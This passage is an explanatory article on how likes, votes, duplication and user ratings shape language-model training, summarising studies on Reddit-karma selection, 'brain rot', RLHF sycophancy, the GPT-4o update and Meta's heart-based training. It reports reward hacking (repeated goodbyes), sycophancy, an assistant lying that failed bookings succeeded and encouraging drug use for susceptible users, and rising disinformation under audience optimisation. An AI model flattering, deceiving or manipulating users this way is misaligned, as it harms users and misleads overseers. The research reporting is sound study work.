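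A determined liar is useful to this method. Someone who reverses 95% of their labels is as informative as someone who gets 95% right, as long as the method can work out which of the two they are. Majority voting can't do that. Ilagan simulated a pool of 50 users, with five rating each message. If 90% of them are trolls who reverse 95% of their labels, and the helpers make mistakes 5% of the time, a given label is correct with probability

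0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14,

and a majority of five random raters would be right only about 2% of the time. In this scenario, latent class analysis recovered the true labels with high accuracy.

The method failed when trolls answered at random. A troll who answers at random 95% of the time is right in 52.5% of cases, so their answers reveal almost nothing about the message. When 90% of users behaved this way, the method sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

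Latent class analysis also cannot determine which of its two groups is the safe one. Ilagan assumes it is the larger, because a decent chatbot produces safe messages more than half of the time. This would be reasonable for ratings of the chatbot's own replies, but riskier for messages from a crowd of trolls. The method can't handle users who give every message the same label, so the analyst has to leave them out. If too many people call everything safe, there may not be enough data left to run it. Ilagan did not test trolls who rate honestly except on one subject, such as a particular nationality. They should be harder to catch because they would look trustworthy on everything else.

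Using five raters per message also has practical drawbacks, because each user has to label five times as many messages, and some of these may come from other people's private conversations with the chatbot.

### Customers' conversations as training data

The large AI companies collect conversations first and train on them later, which is closer to BlenderBot 3's pattern than to the one people imagine for Tay. At the start of 2026, the terms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all allowed training on conversations with their consumer chatbots unless the user switched this off. Anthropic was the last of the three to adopt such terms, in autumn 2025. All three exempted business customers by default.

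These terms establish what the companies may do with a conversation, but the companies mostly don't disclose how many conversations they train on or how they filter them.

Companies probably don't train their models to write like their users. Shuster and colleagues point out that copying the human side of a conversation makes sense only when both sides are doing the same thing, as in LIGHT, a role-playing game where this kind of training had worked well. People who use an assistant ask questions and give orders, and they don't want the assistant to do the same. A company can instead train on the assistant's better answers, use people's ratings as a reward, or look through the logs for failures to correct. With these methods, a user's insult would usually be part of the context, and how the model learned to reply would depend on which replies the company kept or rewarded.

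## Do posts that drew strong reactions count for more in training?

Posts that drew strong reactions don't count for more in ordinary next-token training. The loss does not include likes, shares or replies, so a post with a million likes has the same weight per token as a post with none.

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) counted the likes, retweets, replies and quotes on each of a million tweets from 2021 to 2023. Only 2.8% of the tweets had more than 500 reactions, and they held 2.9% of the tokens. Tweets with no reactions held 39% of the tokens. A model trained on the whole collection would therefore get more than thirteen times as much of its training text from tweets with no reactions as from those with more than 500.

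A scraper may save a post's like count along with the post, so that "12K likes" becomes part of the training text. A model could then learn how posts with high like counts usually read, much as Gao and colleagues' model learned what usually follows a Wikipedia address. That would help it imitate popular posts on request, but training would still give those posts the same weight as any others.

Reactions can still affect training indirectly, by influencing which pages a developer collects, how many copies of a text exist and how much people write in reply. Shocking words might also cause larger changes to the weights, but this depends on how predictable the words are, regardless of how people felt about them.

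### Choosing pages by votes

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the training text for GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted cleaner text than Common Crawl, but checking pages by hand would have cost too much (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). So they collected pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. They took the votes as a sign that people had found a page "interesting, educational, or just funny". The 45 million links yielded about 8 million documents after cleaning.

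This rule favoured popular pages only weakly, since it treated a page with 3 karma the same as one with 30,000. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the documentation for a later open imitation of the corpus, says that OpenAI removed duplicate addresses, so a page that a thousand people had linked to was included only once. OpenAI also collected the linked pages but not the Reddit arguments about them. Since downvotes lower karma, a link that infuriated most of its readers might never have reached 3. But three votes in a forum devoted to despising some group counted as much as three in a chemistry forum, which may be how some of the toxic pages that Gehman and colleagues traced to banned forums entered the corpus.

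In training GPT-3, OpenAI went further and repeated the pages it had chosen this way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, lists five sources of training data and how many times training went through each. One of them, WebText2, is an enlarged version of GPT-2's corpus with the same minimum of 3 karma, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

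| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Share of training | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

A page that Reddit users had upvoted therefore counted about 6.6 times (2.9 / 0.44) as much as a page from the general crawl. (The published figures are slightly inconsistent. If WebText2 supplied 22% of the 300 billion training tokens, training went through it about 3.5 times, and the ratio is nearly 8.) People's reactions clearly gave some text more weight in pretraining here. But Wikipedia, which has no likes, got even more passes. OpenAI was trying to favour good writing and used votes as one sign of it.

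Votes also influenced which pages from Common Crawl survived. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from unfiltered web pages, then gave each page a score from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the favoured sources. It kept pages at random, with a probability that works out as

P(keep) = (2 − score)⁻⁹.

A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept in the corpus, compared with 2.6% for a score of 0.5 and 0.2% for a score of 0. So a page that nobody had posted on Reddit could get in because its vocabulary resembled that of pages people had upvoted. Companies rarely publish such details about their current models, so it is hard to say how much votes still matter.

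### Copies of the same text

People repost and quote what amuses or enrages them, and each copy in a corpus is another training example. In the earlier example, 100 of a phrase's 1,000 continuations were hostile. If a hundred websites copy one of the hostile texts, 200 of 1,100 continuations are hostile. A model then minimizes its loss by giving hostile continuations a probability of 18% instead of 10%, with more than half of that 18% going to the copied wording.

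Most of the repetition in web corpora seems to have little to do with popularity. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence of garbled advertising copy about wedding decorations 61,036 times in C4. Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 came from computer-generated pages that differed only in details such as a place or a product name. In the two news corpora they examined, many near-duplicates arose because several sites had carried the same article. Similarly, in the tweets that Xing and colleagues studied, about 5% of the short, popular ones were exact duplicates, compared with 14% of the long ones that nobody had reacted to.

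Repeating a text in the training data makes a model more likely to recite it. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and let it write without a prompt, more than 1% of its output consisted of passages copied word for word from the corpus. Removing duplicates before training reduced this share about tenfold without making the model worse at predicting new text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that the models trained on deduplicated text memorised less. It also cautions that no method fast enough for such large corpora will find every copy.

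Each additional copy of a text adds less to memorisation than the one before. According to a summary of earlier research in *Merlin* (2026), memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Slightly altered copies contribute about 0.8 times as much as exact ones. We would expect diminishing returns from the training rule, because each copy makes the text more predictable to the model and so reduces the correction the next copy produces. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that when a model seems to have memorised something from a single exposure, it has often rebuilt a template or a common pattern instead. A model will therefore rarely memorise a viral post word for word if the post appears only once in the corpus.

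Repetition can also damage the rest of what a model learns. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens, varied how many times each one appeared, and found that an intermediate number of repeats did the most harm. In the worst case at the largest scale tested, the model did only as well as one trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computing power. The percentage of duplicates in a corpus therefore doesn't predict their effect well unless we also know how often each one occurs.

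Deduplication has long been routine, and it undoes most of the extra weight that a text gains from being copied. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) lists only two exceptions among larger models with documented training data. One was GPT-3, but its developers had removed near-duplicate documents before repeating the sources they favoured.

Short viral posts may be an exception. Lee and colleagues used two methods. The first deletes any string of at least 50 tokens that occurs elsewhere. The second compares whole documents by the five-token sequences they share. If s is the shared fraction, the method flags a pair with probability

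1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰,

which is above 99% when s is 0.8 and about 0.04% when s is 0.5. Now suppose that 500 different news articles quote the same tweet. Half of the tweets in Xing and colleagues' collection have 30 tokens or fewer, so the quotation is probably too short for the first method, and the articles around it are too different for the second. All 500 copies would stay in the corpus.

### Replies and news coverage

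A provocative post also prompts people to write new text. If a 30-token post gets 10,000 replies of the same length, the replies add 300,000 tokens on its subject. Deduplication removes few of them because people phrase their replies differently. Each reply has only its normal weight in training, but the subject takes up far more of the corpus than it would if nobody had replied.

When a post draws strong reactions, the model learns to respond to similar posts as most of the replies do, whether with abuse or objections. Even objections can strengthen the link between a group and an insult, because they still use the group's name and the insult together.

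News coverage also adds text about posts that drew strong reactions. Reporters quoted Tay's worst tweets over and over, so a corpus collected since then probably contains much more text about those few tweets than about all the others. But the reporters quoted the tweets to condemn them, so a model trained on the articles learns to write about Tay more than to imitate it.

No one seems to have tested this route directly. A researcher could do so by training the same model on a set of posts with and without their replies. The size of the effect would depend on whether the developer collects replies, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-2.

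### Surprising words

The remaining idea, that shocking text affects a model more strongly, as it does people, is partly right. Under the training rule, a token with a predicted probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while one with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1. An unexpected slur in a cookery blog will therefore change the weights more than an expected "the".

Training gives a slur the same push as a rare chemical name or a misspelt surname if the model assigned them the same probability. In a thread where every other reply contains a slur, the next one is easy to predict, so it changes the model very little. An insult that outrages thousands of readers can also have little effect if it is already common in the training data.

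Experiments on memorisation fit this account. Researchers sometimes plant strings known as canaries in a corpus and check after training whether the model can reproduce them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that rare tokens make the most effective canaries. Their rarity makes them effective, whether or not anyone finds them offensive. The same paper found that a model had almost completely forgotten a small number of test questions by the end of training, so an example that changes the weights when the model trains on it may have little effect on the finished model.

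A single post is also a tiny part of any one training step. GPT-3's developers combined 3.2 million tokens in each update and capped the overall size of the gradient, which limited how much any one shocking word could change the model.

### Do platforms promote hostile posts?

People can only copy or reply to posts they see, and social media companies largely decide what they see by ranking posts. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking favoured hostility (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and, for comparison, the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which list they came from.

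The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets. Ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. The comparison accounts for whom people chose to follow, which most earlier studies did not, and labels from GPT-4 gave similar results. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and Twitter's name and its owners' priorities have since changed, so the exact figures may not describe X today.

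Participants also said they valued the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's algorithm predicted behaviour such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it, and people do both with posts they dislike. A developer who selects text by total reactions would therefore get a different corpus from one who selects by Reddit karma, which downvotes reduce.

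If a developer collects every public post, ranking alone doesn't change the share of angry posts in the training data, because the developer gets them in the proportion people wrote them. Ranking matters when the developer picks popular posts, or when people copy and answer what the platform shows them. It could also change what people write in the first place, a possibility that Milli and colleagues raise but could not test in their two-week study.

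### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing and colleagues tested what would happen if a developer did pick the popular posts, borrowing the term "brain rot", slang for what trivial online content supposedly does to people. From a million tweets they built two sets of about 1.2 million tokens each. One contained tweets with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 reactions, and the other tweets with more than 100 tokens and no reactions. They took four small open models that had already been through post-training and continued their pretraining with three passes through the tweets. Then they repeated some of the post-training, using 5,000 example instructions.

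The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B with different mixtures of the two sets. The first test measures reasoning on school science questions, and the second measures the ability to find information in long texts. Higher scores are better on both. The third test measures how far the model goes along with harmful requests, and the fourth is the "psychopathy" scale of a personality questionnaire adapted for language models. Higher scores are worse on these two.

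| Share of short, popular tweets | Reasoning | Long texts | Harmful compliance | "Psychopathy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |

Reasoning declined steadily as the share of popular tweets rose. Compliance with harmful requests jumped when that share was somewhere between 20% and 50%, then stayed level. The high psychopathy scores are the least convincing result, because training on long tweets that nobody had liked also raised the score from 2 to 40. In the other three models, the score was 12 or below even after training on the short, popular tweets.

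On the first three tests, the popular tweets did more harm than the ignored ones in all four models, but the gap varied a lot. The long-text score was 20 points lower with popular tweets than with ignored ones in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and less than 1 point lower in Qwen3 4B.

These results are consistent with tokens having equal weight in the loss. The training procedure didn't favour the popular tweets; the researchers selected them and used them for up to 100% of the new training text. The experiment therefore measures how such tweets affect a model once somebody has selected them.

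### Popularity or length?

The two sets of tweets differed in both length and popularity, so Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on sets that differed only in length or only in popularity. The table gives the score after training on short tweets minus the score after long ones, and the score after popular tweets minus the score after ignored ones.

| Test | Short against long | Popular against ignored | Both together |
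|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −10.0 | −16.6 | −14.9 |
| Long texts | −16.9 | −13.7 | −18.7 |
| Harmful compliance | +28.6 | +6.4 | +20.8 |

Popularity mattered more than length for reasoning, but length mattered far more for compliance with harmful requests. Popularity was the better indicator of brain rot in only one of these three tests, although the paper's abstract calls it the better indicator overall.

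Training on popular tweets impaired reasoning, and most of the resulting wrong answers contained no reasoning at all. The share was 75% after training on short, popular tweets, compared with 30% after training on tweets that were merely short. Popular tweets may more often state a conclusion without arguing for it, and a model trained to continue them would learn to do the same. The study did not test this explanation.

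The short, popular tweets were also slightly more toxic than the long, ignored ones, with average toxicity scores of 0.052 and 0.031 in samples of 5,000. But this probably doesn't explain why the models became more compliant. In a parallel experiment, Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort tweets by quality, separating clickbait and conspiracy theories from thoughtful posts. Those two sets differed more in toxicity (0.054 against 0.017), yet harmful compliance differed by only about 1 point on average across the four models, compared with about 12 points for the sets chosen by popularity and length.

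None of the tests counted insults or stereotypes in the models' own writing. A model that helps with a harmful request may do so politely, so the study provides little evidence on whether popular posts make a model abusive.

### How much of the damage came from popular posts?

Further training on any text can weaken what a model learned in post-training. To measure this, Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on the same amount of ordinary web text from C4 and on tweets picked at random.

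| Training text | Reasoning | Long texts | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Web pages from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Random tweets caused about three-quarters of the damage to performance on long texts and nearly four-fifths of the increase in harmful compliance. Popular tweets made up only about 3% of the tokens in the full collection, so they can hardly be responsible for those effects. But random tweets lowered reasoning scores by about the same amount as web pages did, while short, popular tweets lowered them by nearly 10 points more.

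The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. With a rate ten times lower, the gap between popular and ignored tweets on long texts shrank from about 19 points to 4. At the original rate, the harm was hard to reverse. Even post-training on 50,000 examples instead of 5,000 left the model about 17 points worse than the original model on both reasoning and harmful compliance.

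Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The paper reports long-text scores of 80.0 and 85.2 for what appears to be the same half-and-half mixture. The study has had plenty of press coverage, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. Xing and colleagues suggest screening posts by engagement before continual pretraining. But their results with random tweets suggest that removing only the popular ones would leave most of the problem with harmful compliance.

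## What happens when users' reactions become the training signal?

Likes don't affect how much an example counts in pretraining, but many developers later use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and people or another model score them. Each score determines how much a reply changes the model's weights, and in which direction. If the scores come from users' reactions, those reactions determine how much each example counts.

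### How a score becomes a weight

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure in plain terms. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write replies and rates them, then updates the model to make higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Researchers call the standard form of this update a policy gradient:

change in weights = η × (r − b) × ∇ log π(reply | prompt).

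Here π(reply | prompt) is the probability that the model gives the whole reply, and ∇ log π is the direction that makes the reply more probable. The reply's score is r, the baseline b is typically the average score of replies to the same prompt, and η is the learning rate. The update makes replies that score above average more likely and those below average less likely, in proportion to the difference.

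If r − b were 1 for every text, and the texts came from people instead of the model, this would be the same as next-token training. The score therefore adds a judgement of each text that the pretraining loss lacks.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak poem. The model is equally likely to praise it or point out its faults, and raters give the flattering reply 0.8 and the frank one 0.5. The average is 0.65, so the flattering reply gets a weight of +0.15 and the frank one −0.15. The frank reply becomes less likely even though its score is positive, because the flattering reply scored higher.

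Next-token training would stop once the model matched the proportions in its data. Reward training has no such stopping point, and without a restraint the flattering reply would end up with nearly all of the probability. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result for where such training ends (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each reply's final probability is proportional to

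original probability × e^(β × score),

where β is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Flattering reply | Frank reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 5 | 82% | 18% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% |

Because people can't score every reply, developers usually train a reward model to predict their judgements. Raters compare pairs of replies, and the reward model learns scores that fit their choices, usually by the rule

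P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Under this rule, scores of 0.8 and 0.5 mean that raters prefer the flattering reply in 57% of comparisons. At a pressure of 10, training on that slight preference produces a model that flatters 95% of the time.

### Strong reactions can count against a reply

If the frank reply makes people angry and its score drops to 0.1, the average falls to 0.45 and the weights become +0.35 and −0.35, more than twice as large as before. The stronger reaction changes the model more, but it makes the frank reply less likely. Likewise, if users give an insult a thumbs-down, training on their ratings makes insults rarer.

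Some measures of engagement don't record whether a user's reaction was good or bad. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chatbots behind its user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta selected training examples partly by predicting whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. An angry message counts too, so a provocative chatbot reply could score well because people hated it, unless a safety filter removed the exchange.

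### Approval and quality

Ratings measure approval, which reflects quality only if raters can recognise a good reply and are willing to reward it. Shapira and colleagues tested this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

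They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, but less sycophantic on the others, which were the majority. Training on preferences can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which replies the raters prefer.

Sycophancy also has other sources. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Base models already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they leaned further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. But when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers,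 while the post-trained models gave up many of theirs. The tendency to give in appeared once the models had been trained on example replies, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family of models and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

Users may also approve of a reply because they can't see what went wrong. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models do 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have satisfied the user. A separate model judged satisfaction from the user's reaction. In a customer-service test, the customer could see the conversation but not the company's database. The judge read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected were failures that the customer had thanked the model for.

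In a shopping test where users knew what they had received, an early version of the judge counted polite thanks as success, and three of five models collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With that version, four of five models stayed close to the ideal result for two weeks, though they declined later. Across 97 two-week runs, models with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to end up worse (rank correlation of −0.81).

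### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, which was longer, described several changes, including to memory and the freshness of the training data, that had each looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift.

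The company called this an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights of the different rewards or compare versions trained with and without the ratings, so it's unknown how much the ratings contributed to the problem. Ratings may still be useful, since the company also noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted a trial with a small number of users, which had gone well. Such trials counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly checking the model with the same kind of signal it had added to the training. Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

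### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has published much more detail about training on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot gave to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

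| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model trained most heavily on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one.

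Han and colleagues state that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, but scores for both fell. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%. The 28% increase in hearts is much more certain, but it was only from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 replies.

Meta was more cautious with its character chatbots. Nie and colleagues report on 15 successive versions, eight of which they released to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The researchers judged predicted thumbs-ups unsuitable as a direct reward, for reasons similar to the problem with hearts. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom gave one to a clarifying question, even a useful one. The share of positive reactions also differed between romantic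 role-play and requests for images, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.

Even with annotators, training could go too far. A reward model trained on public conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. A second one, trained on internal conversations, scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. When users tried version 12, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

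Neither project made its chatbot noticeably nastier. Han and colleagues' models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. In Nie and colleagues' project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Neither paper reports whether the replies contained more stereotypes or agreed more often with users' prejudices.

### Manipulating the users most open to it

A model can also learn to give different users different replies. In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small assistant from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The assistant had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of the tests.

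In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The assistant learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. In another, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the assistant learned to agree strongly with even extreme opinions. In a third, users talked about personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up when the assistant encouraged it.

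These users were 2% of the total in one version of the experiment, yet the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The formula shows how so few people can have this effect. Suppose encouragement scores 1 with the susceptible users and 0 with the rest, while sensible advice scores 0.2 and 0.9. If the model can't tell the groups apart, encouragement averages 0.02 and sensible advice 0.89, so training eliminates encouragement. If it can tell them apart, the susceptible users' prompts are a separate context, in which encouragement scores higher, 1 against 0.2, however many other users there are. The descriptions of the susceptible users hinted that they were gullible, but the researchers also got the effect without those hints.

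Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. Scores on the toxicity test, drawn from *RealToxicityPrompts*, barely moved because a reply that warmly encourages someone to take heroin contains no abuse. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking test the assistant started talking users out of their trips instead of lying to them.

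Williams and colleagues designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn if such users exist, but not how common they are or how strongly real ones would react.

### Moloch's Bargain

An audience can reward a message without anyone intending to encourage harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o mini then simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose between them. The researchers trained the model only on the winning message. The table below shows results from a second method, in which the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about the messages.

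GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content:

| Share of messages with | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour (social media) | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
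| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The populist rhetoric is closest to the hostility discussed so far. Before training, one candidate's message called him a defender of the Constitution, but afterwards it attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from models trained by different methods. Its election figures even come from different base models. The gains are also smaller than they sound, since "6.3%" means the trained model won 56.3% of comparisons with the original.

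Most of the harmful behaviours increased, but the audience's preferences may not always have been the cause. After training with the second method, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.5% of comparisons, so the audience hardly preferred them, yet misrepresentation still rose by about 40%. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from the training itself, but the main results don't include one.

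El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This supports the claim that the training made the descriptions more persuasive to humans, but it doesn't show that people chose them because they were misleading.

### Who rates, and what they are asked

Preference training is also the main way that developers have made assistants less abusive than the base models underneath. Recall the phrase that writers in a corpus followed with hostility 10% of the time. If raters prefer a civil continuation in 95% of comparisons, the gap in score is about 3. With an optimisation pressure of 1, the share of hostile continuations falls to

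0.1 × e^−3 / (0.1 × e^−3 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%.

The method works equally well in the other direction. If an audience preferred hostility just as strongly, the share would rise to 69%.

Users and trained annotators often reward different things. Han and colleagues found that the reward model trained on users' heart reactions penalised justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a reply that turns them down. Filtering its training data barely helped, so they relied instead on the separate safety reward, trained on expert annotators' judgements of harmful replies. Williams and colleagues point out that an annotator is also harder to manipulate than a user, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its reply. Organised trolls also can't swamp the ratings as easily if the developer chooses the raters.

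Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards will be more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own prompts, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. They have not tested this, but thumbs-up buttons do collect ratings from the people who wrote the prompts.

Scores from hired annotators can be unreliable, particularly if the question is vague. Nie and colleagues had three annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. A reward model trained on their choices matched a randomly picked annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 71% when all three had agreed. Annotators can also be prejudiced. If annotators who tend to label African American English toxic scored a chatbot's replies, training would steer the chatbot away from the dialect. A politely worded stereotype wouldn't lower a reply's score unless the instructions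 told raters to look for stereotypes, and even careful raters would struggle to spot one because they see only one or two replies at a time.

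## If a model can recognise toxic text, why does it learn it anyway?

A large language model can make many of the same judgements about a chatbot's replies that developers pay annotators to make. If it is shown a threat and asked whether it is one, it will usually answer yes, yet it may also have learned to write threats from its training text. This seems odd if we think of training as a kind of reading, since a sensible reader could notice that a page was hateful and ignore it.

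The puzzle comes from treating three abilities as one. A model *recognises* toxic text if its answers or internal activations distinguish that text from harmless text. It *discounts* toxic text while learning if a hateful page affects its later behaviour less than other pages do. It *declines to produce* toxic text if it writes something else where abuse would be a likely continuation. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the others. The claim that models "cannot tell good from bad" has been wrong about large models for years if it means that they fail to recognise toxic text.

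### Asking a model about its own output

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) tested whether base models can recognise toxic text. They put a sentence in quotation marks, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The questions covered six properties, including toxicity, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. For each property, they used the 10,000 GPT-2-generated sentences that Perspective scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest.

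The smallest version of GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 72.7% of the time on average, and T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, was right 87.3% of the time. Borderline sentences would have been harder, and Perspective, which supplied the reference answers, makes mistakes. But on toxicity, the largest GPT-2 agreed with Perspective about as closely as people had in Gehman and colleagues' small sample (correlations of 0.64 and 0.65). So GPT-2 could often recognise toxic text, even though it was known to produce it.

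The model gives such a verdict only when somebody asks for it, and only about text that already exists. To use the same knowledge earlier, Schick and colleagues proposed running the model twice for every word. The first run continues the text as usual. The second run continues it after an added line such as "The following text contains a threat", which makes threatening words more likely. The software then compares the two probabilities for each word:

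difference = P(word | text) − P(word | added line + text).

Suppose "hurt" has a probability of 2% in the first run and 10% in the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives a negative number, so the software makes "hurt" less likely. If "help" has probabilities of 5% and 3%, the result is positive and the software doesn't adjust it. The model's knowledge of what a threat looks like affects the output only because somebody wrote a program to apply it.

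### Adding 4chan to the training text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how much abusive text models trained on and measured both how well the models recognised toxicity and how much of it they produced. They suspected that a model trained on filtered text forms only a blurred internal concept of toxicity, which would make toxicity hard to suppress without damaging something else.

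Their reasoning starts from the way models store concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's activations, but a model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If N concepts share M dimensions, the highest entanglement among them is at least

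√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)].

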